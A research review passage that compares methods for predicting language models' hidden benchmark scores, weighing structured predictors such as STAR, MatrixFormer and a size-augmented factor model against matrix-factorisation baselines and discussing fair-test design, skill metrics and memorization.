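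Zhang and colleagues compared their curve only with the three other boundaries in the table, none of which is a factor model. Comparing it with a factor model would be difficult because a factor model predicts a particular model's score, while a boundary describes what the best models achieve. Zhang and colleagues also ran PCA on the six benchmarks and fit boundaries to the first three components. The first boundary rose clearly with compute, while the other two were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues found that the second and third components generally followed compute within a single family, though less closely than the first. Compute may therefore help predict a new model's general level, but predicting its relative strength in code or mathematics probably requires data from earlier models in its family.

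## Tests of structured predictors against the latent-factor baseline

A structured model justifies its extra assumptions only if it predicts hidden scores better than a latent-factor baseline does. Few papers test this cleanly. Many use a weak baseline or change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement.

### What a fair test needs

The structured predictor and the latent-factor baseline must use the same known scores and predict the same hidden ones, because even a single method's error can differ greatly between tables. BenchPress's error, for example, differed greatly between its own table and HELM.

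The predictor and the baseline also need the same cutoff date. For a factor model, this means removing every score published after that date. For a language model, the cutoff must also apply to the training data, because the model may have memorized scores that were online when it was trained. Web search can also expose it to scores published after the cutoff.

The baseline has to be good. In the main BenchPress test, probabilistic matrix factorisation (PMF) had a median absolute error (MedAE) of 8.16 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. A structured model with a MedAE of 6 points on the same cells would have an error 26% lower than PMF's but 30% higher than BenchPress's.

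Coverage should be equal too, so that neither predictor gains by skipping difficult cells.

Finally, a test should report the uncertainty of the difference between the two predictors' errors. Suppose a baseline has errors of 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 points on three splits of the data, and a structured model has errors of 3.8, 4.7 and 5.8. The structured model is better on every split, by 0.2 or 0.3 points. Separate uncertainties for the two predictors would hide this consistency, because each predictor's error varies by about two points between splits. Smola pairs all his comparisons by split because the difference between good methods of choosing benchmarks is often smaller than the variation in one method's results between splits.

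### Measuring skill

We can express the result of such a test as a skill:

skill = 1 − (error of the structured model / error of the baseline).

If the baseline's error is 5 points and the structured model's is 4, the skill is 20%. A skill of zero means the extra structure has not reduced the error, and a negative skill means the structured model is worse.

Skill depends on the baseline, as the PMF example shows, and on the error measure. A 20% reduction in root mean squared error is a 36% reduction in mean squared error, so percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same measure.

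### Filling gaps in a table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used their own table to compare BenchPress with two kinds of structured predictor. One was the observational scaling law, which extracts factors from a fixed set of benchmarks and uses them to predict performance on other tasks. The other was GPT-5.5, which predicted each hidden score from the results of five similar models.

| Predictor | MedAE | Skill against BenchPress |
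|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, real names shown | 3.50 | +24% |
| BenchPress | 4.63 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, names hidden | 4.70 | −2% |
| Observational scaling law, eight benchmarks | 5.94 | −28% |
| Observational scaling law, whole table filled in first | 12.17 | −163% |

The observational scaling law requires a nearly complete block of scores, which this table does not have. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore filled in missing scores in two ways, once for only the eight benchmarks with the most scores and once for the entire table, more than three-quarters of which was empty. The error was much larger when they filled the entire table, which shows that a regression can predict poorly when most of its inputs are estimates.

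Even the version with eight benchmarks was at a disadvantage because it did not use a model's scores on the other 125, while BenchPress used all of them. It also needed a separate regression for each target, and some benchmarks had scores from as few as two models, fewer than the number of coefficients to estimate. Its skill would still be +41% against the benchmark mean, which had an error of 10.04 points.

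The test that produced the −28% compares two ways of using factors from benchmark scores. It shows that a method designed for dense tables does poorly on a sparse one. The result is not evidence about the value of compute, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe no compute data in this test, and at least 47 of the 84 models are closed, so their compute is mostly unpublished.

The same people designed the baseline and ran the test. They tried hundreds of configurations when choosing BenchPress but report only two versions of the observational scaling law, which its own designers might have adapted better. Each method's error covers only the cells it predicted, and the published comparison does not list how many that was. Hiding scores at random also suits matrix completion, because each model keeps many of its other scores and similar models usually remain in the table.

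### What GPT-5.5 knew

Without names, GPT-5.5 nearly matched BenchPress with less information. It saw only the target model's known scores and those of five other models chosen for their correlation with the target, whereas BenchPress learned from the whole table. The prompt also limited GPT-5.5 to a quick estimate with no calculations shown. A language model that could run a regression on the full table might do better, so the −2% is not a limit on what language models can do with anonymous scores.

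When given model and benchmark names, GPT-5.5 had information that BenchPress lacked. A structured predictor can legitimately use the knowledge that a benchmark tests competition mathematics, or that a model is a small member of a certain family, but not recall of the hidden score. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the scores, because many of the models in the table came out in 2024 and 2025, well before its release in April 2026, and their scores were widely available online.

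The simplest way to separate the language model's understanding from its memory is to have it predict scores published after its training data ends. If the 24% advantage persisted on those scores, memorised results could not explain it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not split their results by date, so the 24% is best treated as an upper estimate of how much GPT-5.5's understanding of the names helped in this set-up.

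### Adding descriptions of models and benchmarks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt to add such information, using a much smaller network, in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*. They collected scores for 72 models on 29 tasks, covering 56% of the model-task pairs. They also recorded 12 features of each model, such as its family, size and context window, and four features of each task, such as the ability it targets.

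One study compared ordinary matrix factorisation with a neural network that learns a list of numbers for each model and each task, much like factors, but combines them more flexibly than by multiplying and adding. It then gave the network the recorded features, either alongside the learned numbers or in place of them.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Skill against factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 9.5 | 0% |
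| Neural network, scores only | 8.9 | +6% |
| Neural network, scores and features | 7.9 | +17% |
| Neural network, features only | 8.6 | +10% |

Only part of the full method's 17% skill comes from the features. The network without them has a skill of 6%, and adding them lowers its error by a further 12%. The full method's skill rises to 42% when the same predictions are scored by mean squared error. The features seem to help most by preventing large misses.

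The result for features alone is less surprising given that twelve features are probably enough to identify most of the 72 models. The network can therefore learn a level for each model without seeing its name. This works when the hidden scores come from models that also have known scores, but it may not work for a new model.

The baseline is also weak. Zhang and colleagues' factorisation, as they write it, has no offsets and no penalty. In the BenchPress comparison, replacing PMF with a factor model that has offsets reduced the MedAE by 43%. The two comparisons use different tables, so we cannot subtract one effect from the other, but a better factor model might have removed the whole 17% advantage.

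### New models with a few scores

*STAR* tests a combination of matrix completion and a language model on recent models with almost no scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, used a table of 285 models, mostly vision-language models, on 28 benchmarks, with about 76% of the cells filled. Their method has three steps:

1. Search the web, research papers and Hugging Face for descriptions of the model and the benchmark.
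2. Convert the descriptions into lists of numbers, and use these to help estimate the factors in a PMF model.
3. Ask a language model to compare the prediction with the scores of related and similar models, then propose an adjustment and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The final prediction is

statistical prediction + confidence × adjustment.

For example, the second step predicted a score of 95.65 for InternVL3-78B on one version of MMBench, a general test of image understanding. The language model compared this prediction with the scores of an earlier model in the same family (88.4) and models of similar size (86.8 to 88.2). It then lowered the prediction to 88.65, which was within 0.15 points of the true score.

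In the main test, 194 models released before January 2025 kept all their scores, and 91 newer models kept 5% of theirs, an average of 1.4 known scores per newer model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the language model and reported its knowledge cutoff as September 2024. They turned off its own web search, limited the retrieved documents to the first eight days after each model's release, and removed benchmark scores from those documents.

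| Method | Mean absolute error | Skill against PMF |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 5.69 | +30% |
| PMF with retrieved descriptions | 6.47 | +21% |
| Basic PMF | 8.18 | 0% |
| Neural network, based on Zhang and colleagues | 8.95 | −9% |
| Regression, based on Sloth | 8.98 | −10% |
| Language model with retrieved descriptions | 9.25 | −13% |
| Average of model and benchmark means | 9.74 | −19% |
| Principal components, based on observational scaling laws | 11.82 | −44% |
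| Language model with structured descriptions only | 16.55 | −102% |

Language models did poorly on their own, but one improved the predictions when it started from a statistical estimate. The three earlier structured methods all did worse than basic PMF. This is useful independent evidence, since Wang and colleagues had no reason to favour PMF. But they tested an extreme case, masking 95% of the scores, which leaves far too few to estimate principal components well.

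STAR's skill of 30% is probably too high, again because of the baseline. In a later test of STAR's components, Wang and colleagues report a PMF without descriptions that is more accurate than the PMF in their main comparison. Measured by the average of the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error, the main baseline's error is 10.50, the better PMF's is 9.00 and STAR's is 7.22. STAR's skill is therefore 31% against the main baseline and 20% against the better one. The same change of baseline lowers the skill of PMF with retrieved descriptions from 22% to 9%. Neither baseline includes BenchPress's model offsets, which could matter a great deal when only one or two scores are known.

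Memorization is unlikely to explain the gain from the language model. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out before any of the 91 test models, the error rose only from 7.22 to 7.28. The retrieved documents mattered more. Without them, the error was 8.64, worse than the 8.21 of the statistical prediction the language model was meant to improve. A language model therefore seems to improve the prediction only when it has specific evidence about the new model.

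STAR's advantage over PMF also shrinks as more scores become known. Wang and colleagues combine accuracy and ranking into one total. STAR leads on this total by 8.48 points when they hide 95% of the new models' scores and by 2.46 points when they hide 40%. We should expect this, since a model's own scores gradually make the descriptions redundant.

### A pretrained completion model

MatrixFormer is a neural network with about 78 million parameters. Its developers trained it on more than a million synthetic tables, many of them low-rank and with various patterns of missing cells. It fills the gaps in a real table without further training. Because it uses only scores and no descriptions, it is a candidate for a better baseline rather than a structured model in the sense used here.

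*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* tests it on four of Smola's tables against the Gaussian predictor, which uses the correlations between benchmarks. The comparison meets most of the conditions for a fair test. Both methods get the same earlier models and the same known scores, and both must predict every hidden score of each held-out model. With 15 benchmarks revealed, the root mean squared errors, in standard deviations of each benchmark's scores, are:

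| Table | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Gaussian | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier BenchPress table | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 | +23% |
| Pooled leaderboards | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 | +15% |
| Text-embedding tasks | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 | −1% |
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 | −7% |

MatrixFormer has an advantage only on the two sparse tables, where correlations are hard to estimate. On the BenchPress table, the Gaussian predictor's error is close to that of guessing each benchmark's average, so a 23% improvement over the Gaussian predictor is modest.

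One unusual model accounts for much of the gain on the pooled leaderboards. In one of the ten folds, a revealed benchmark had only two scores among the earlier models, and a held-out model scored 15 standard deviations above their mean. The Gaussian predictor's errors in that fold were very large. Without that fold, the errors are 0.602 and 0.637, and the skill falls from 15% to 5%.

The test of MatrixFormer has no low-rank baseline ("BenchPress" there is only the name of a table), so it is unclear whether MatrixFormer would beat the BenchPress method on sparse tables. Pretraining does not guarantee success, since Smola found that TabImpute, an earlier pretrained network, did far worse than the Gaussian predictor.

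### New models with no scores

A factor model knows nothing specific about a model without scores, so structured predictors should have their clearest advantage here. Wang and colleagues held out three groups of models and hid all of their scores. The errors below are again averages of the mean absolute and root mean squared errors:

| Held-out models | PMF | PMF with descriptions | STAR | STAR's skill |
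|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures | 9.81 | 10.64 | 9.19 | +6% |
| New training methods | 11.74 | 9.04 | 8.44 | +28% |
| Next-generation capabilities | 13.22 | 9.82 | 8.75 | +34% |

Model descriptions made the statistical predictions worse for new architectures. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the method had learned from descriptions of ordinary models did not apply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

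The 34% for next-generation models needs a stronger baseline than PMF. Frontier models usually score well above the average of earlier models, so a predictor that used only the release date could also beat PMF. A baseline that extrapolates the trend in a single capability measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, would show how much the descriptions add beyond the release date.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models, such as Llama 2 70B, comparing the neural network with a scaling law. With no known scores, the scaling law had the lower mean squared error, but its predictions clustered around 50%, while the network's predictions better reflected the differences between tasks. With two known scores, the network had the lower error. The comparison did not include a factor model.

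The tests of Sloth come closer to a direct comparison. On the three families in the previous section, Sloth's skill was 37% to 56% against a baseline that predicted principal components from compute, though that baseline used untransformed percentages.

### New benchmarks

If a benchmark has no scores yet, matrix completion cannot estimate its level or loadings, and so cannot predict how models will score on it. The best simple guess for a model's score is its average on other benchmarks. A description of the new benchmark could improve on this guess by indicating how hard the benchmark is.

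Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested this with 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each score, a language model wrote a description of the task and the test set-up, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. Other language models then predicted the score from the description.

| Predictor | Papers from 2023–2024 | Papers from 2025 |
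|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Nearest descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Average of all the test scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |

Memory seems to explain little of GPT-5's success. Its skill against the average is 31% for the older papers and 36% for the newer ones, which appeared after its knowledge cutoff. Its mean absolute error was also similar for datasets that were new in 2025 (15.1 points) and for established ones (14.7 points).

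Since the test covers only two models, the overall average is close to each model's own average and is a reasonable stand-in for the simple guess above. It has a slight advantage because Park and colleagues computed it from the scores being predicted. In a small pilot study, seven doctoral students had an error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for the overall average on the same questions.

A prediction with an error of nearly 15 points can't replace a test, but it may help a benchmark's designers judge whether a task is likely to be far too easy or too hard. Once other models have taken the benchmark, their scores are much more informative than descriptions. In Wang and colleagues' test with 1.4 known scores per model, a language model working from descriptions alone had twice the error of PMF.

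To test STAR on new benchmarks, Wang and colleagues hid every score in mathematics, reading text in images, or Chinese-language tasks. STAR's average error was 16.60 points and PMF's was 43.95, a skill of 62%. An error of 44 points suggests that PMF failed completely. When a benchmark has no scores, PMF's factors for it shrink to zero, and unless the method first subtracts an average, the predicted score is also close to zero. In the earlier test on the same collection, guessing the overall average gave an error of 14.60. That test hid different scores, so the comparison does not show that STAR is worse than an average, but the 62% is almost no evidence about whether it is better.

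### Adding model size to a factor model

Kearns combined scale and factors in a single statistical model, the structured capabilities model:

capability = weight × log(parameters) + the model's own deviation

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + benchmark noise.

The transformed score is a logit that allows for guessing, log((score − chance)/(1 − score)). Larger models tend to have higher capabilities, but two models of the same size can differ. Kearns fitted five factors to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and compared the fit with that of an ordinary factor analysis on the same transformed scores:

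| Measure (lower is better) | Factors only | Factors and model size |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1,547 | 2,127 |
| Approximation error (RMSEA) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The first two measures compare the correlations that the model implies with those in the data. AIC and BIC measure how probable the scores are under the model, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Adding size worsens the first two measures and improves AIC and BIC.

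These results are compatible. The ordinary factor model only has to reproduce the correlations between tasks, while the structured model also has to reproduce each task's correlation with size. The structured model has a lower AIC because an AI model's size is informative about its scores. The gap in AIC is about what we would expect if size explained half of the variance in the combination of factors that it predicts best. This confirms that larger AI models tend to score higher, but it does not show that size helps predict a score once the model's other scores are known.

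Kearns also argues that the structured model removes a dominant factor that mainly reflects size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw percentages, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But an ordinary factor analysis of the transformed scores gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The change of scale therefore removed the dominant factor, and adding model size made little difference.

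### Predicting stronger models

Kearns tested predictions of stronger models' scores on a new benchmark. He held out one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of models on the held-out task to learn how scores on it depend on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%.

| Method | Mean squared error on the strongest 20% |
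|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Model size only | 3.561 |

The errors are in squared units of the transformed scale. The structured model's skill against the observational scaling law is 22%, but one task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for 70% of the difference. Without that task, the skill is 10%.

The difference is not statistically significant. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637, which matches the result of a test that treats the two methods' errors as independent samples. A paired test is more appropriate because both methods predicted the same 19 tasks. On the published errors, it gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is stronger evidence of a difference but still weak.

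Even a significant result would not show that model size helps. The structured model estimated its factors from transformed scores with separate noise terms, while the observational scaling law used principal components of raw percentages. Any of these differences could explain the gain. Comparing the structured model with an ordinary factor analysis of the transformed scores would have isolated the effect of size, but Kearns included that factor analysis only in the comparison of fit.

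The strongest models' scores on the other 18 tasks helped to determine the factors, so these models were not entirely new to either method. Predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table is harder. Low-rank completion did badly in the closest test of this, which predicted the strongest 30% of models from the weaker half, so a structured model has plenty of room to improve on it.

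Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that observational scaling laws are better suited to this problem than BenchPress, though they did not test this. Their release-date test, which predicts the scores of 27 models using older ones, would have been a natural place to do so, but they report only BenchPress's results there.

### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies tests BenchPress against Sloth, STAR, MatrixFormer or a trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index on the same hidden scores. None of them adds compute or model size to a tuned factor model with offsets while keeping everything else the same, which would be the most direct way to measure what that information contributes.

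A prospective test could fill most of these gaps. Researchers would freeze a score table on a given date, publish each method's predictions for models and benchmarks that are not yet out, and wait for the results. Because the results would not exist yet, they could not be in a language model's training data or be used to tune a method. Each method could predict a new model's scores several times, first with none of that model's scores known, then with one, five and ten. The newest models would also show how well each method predicts scores for models with abilities beyond those in the table.
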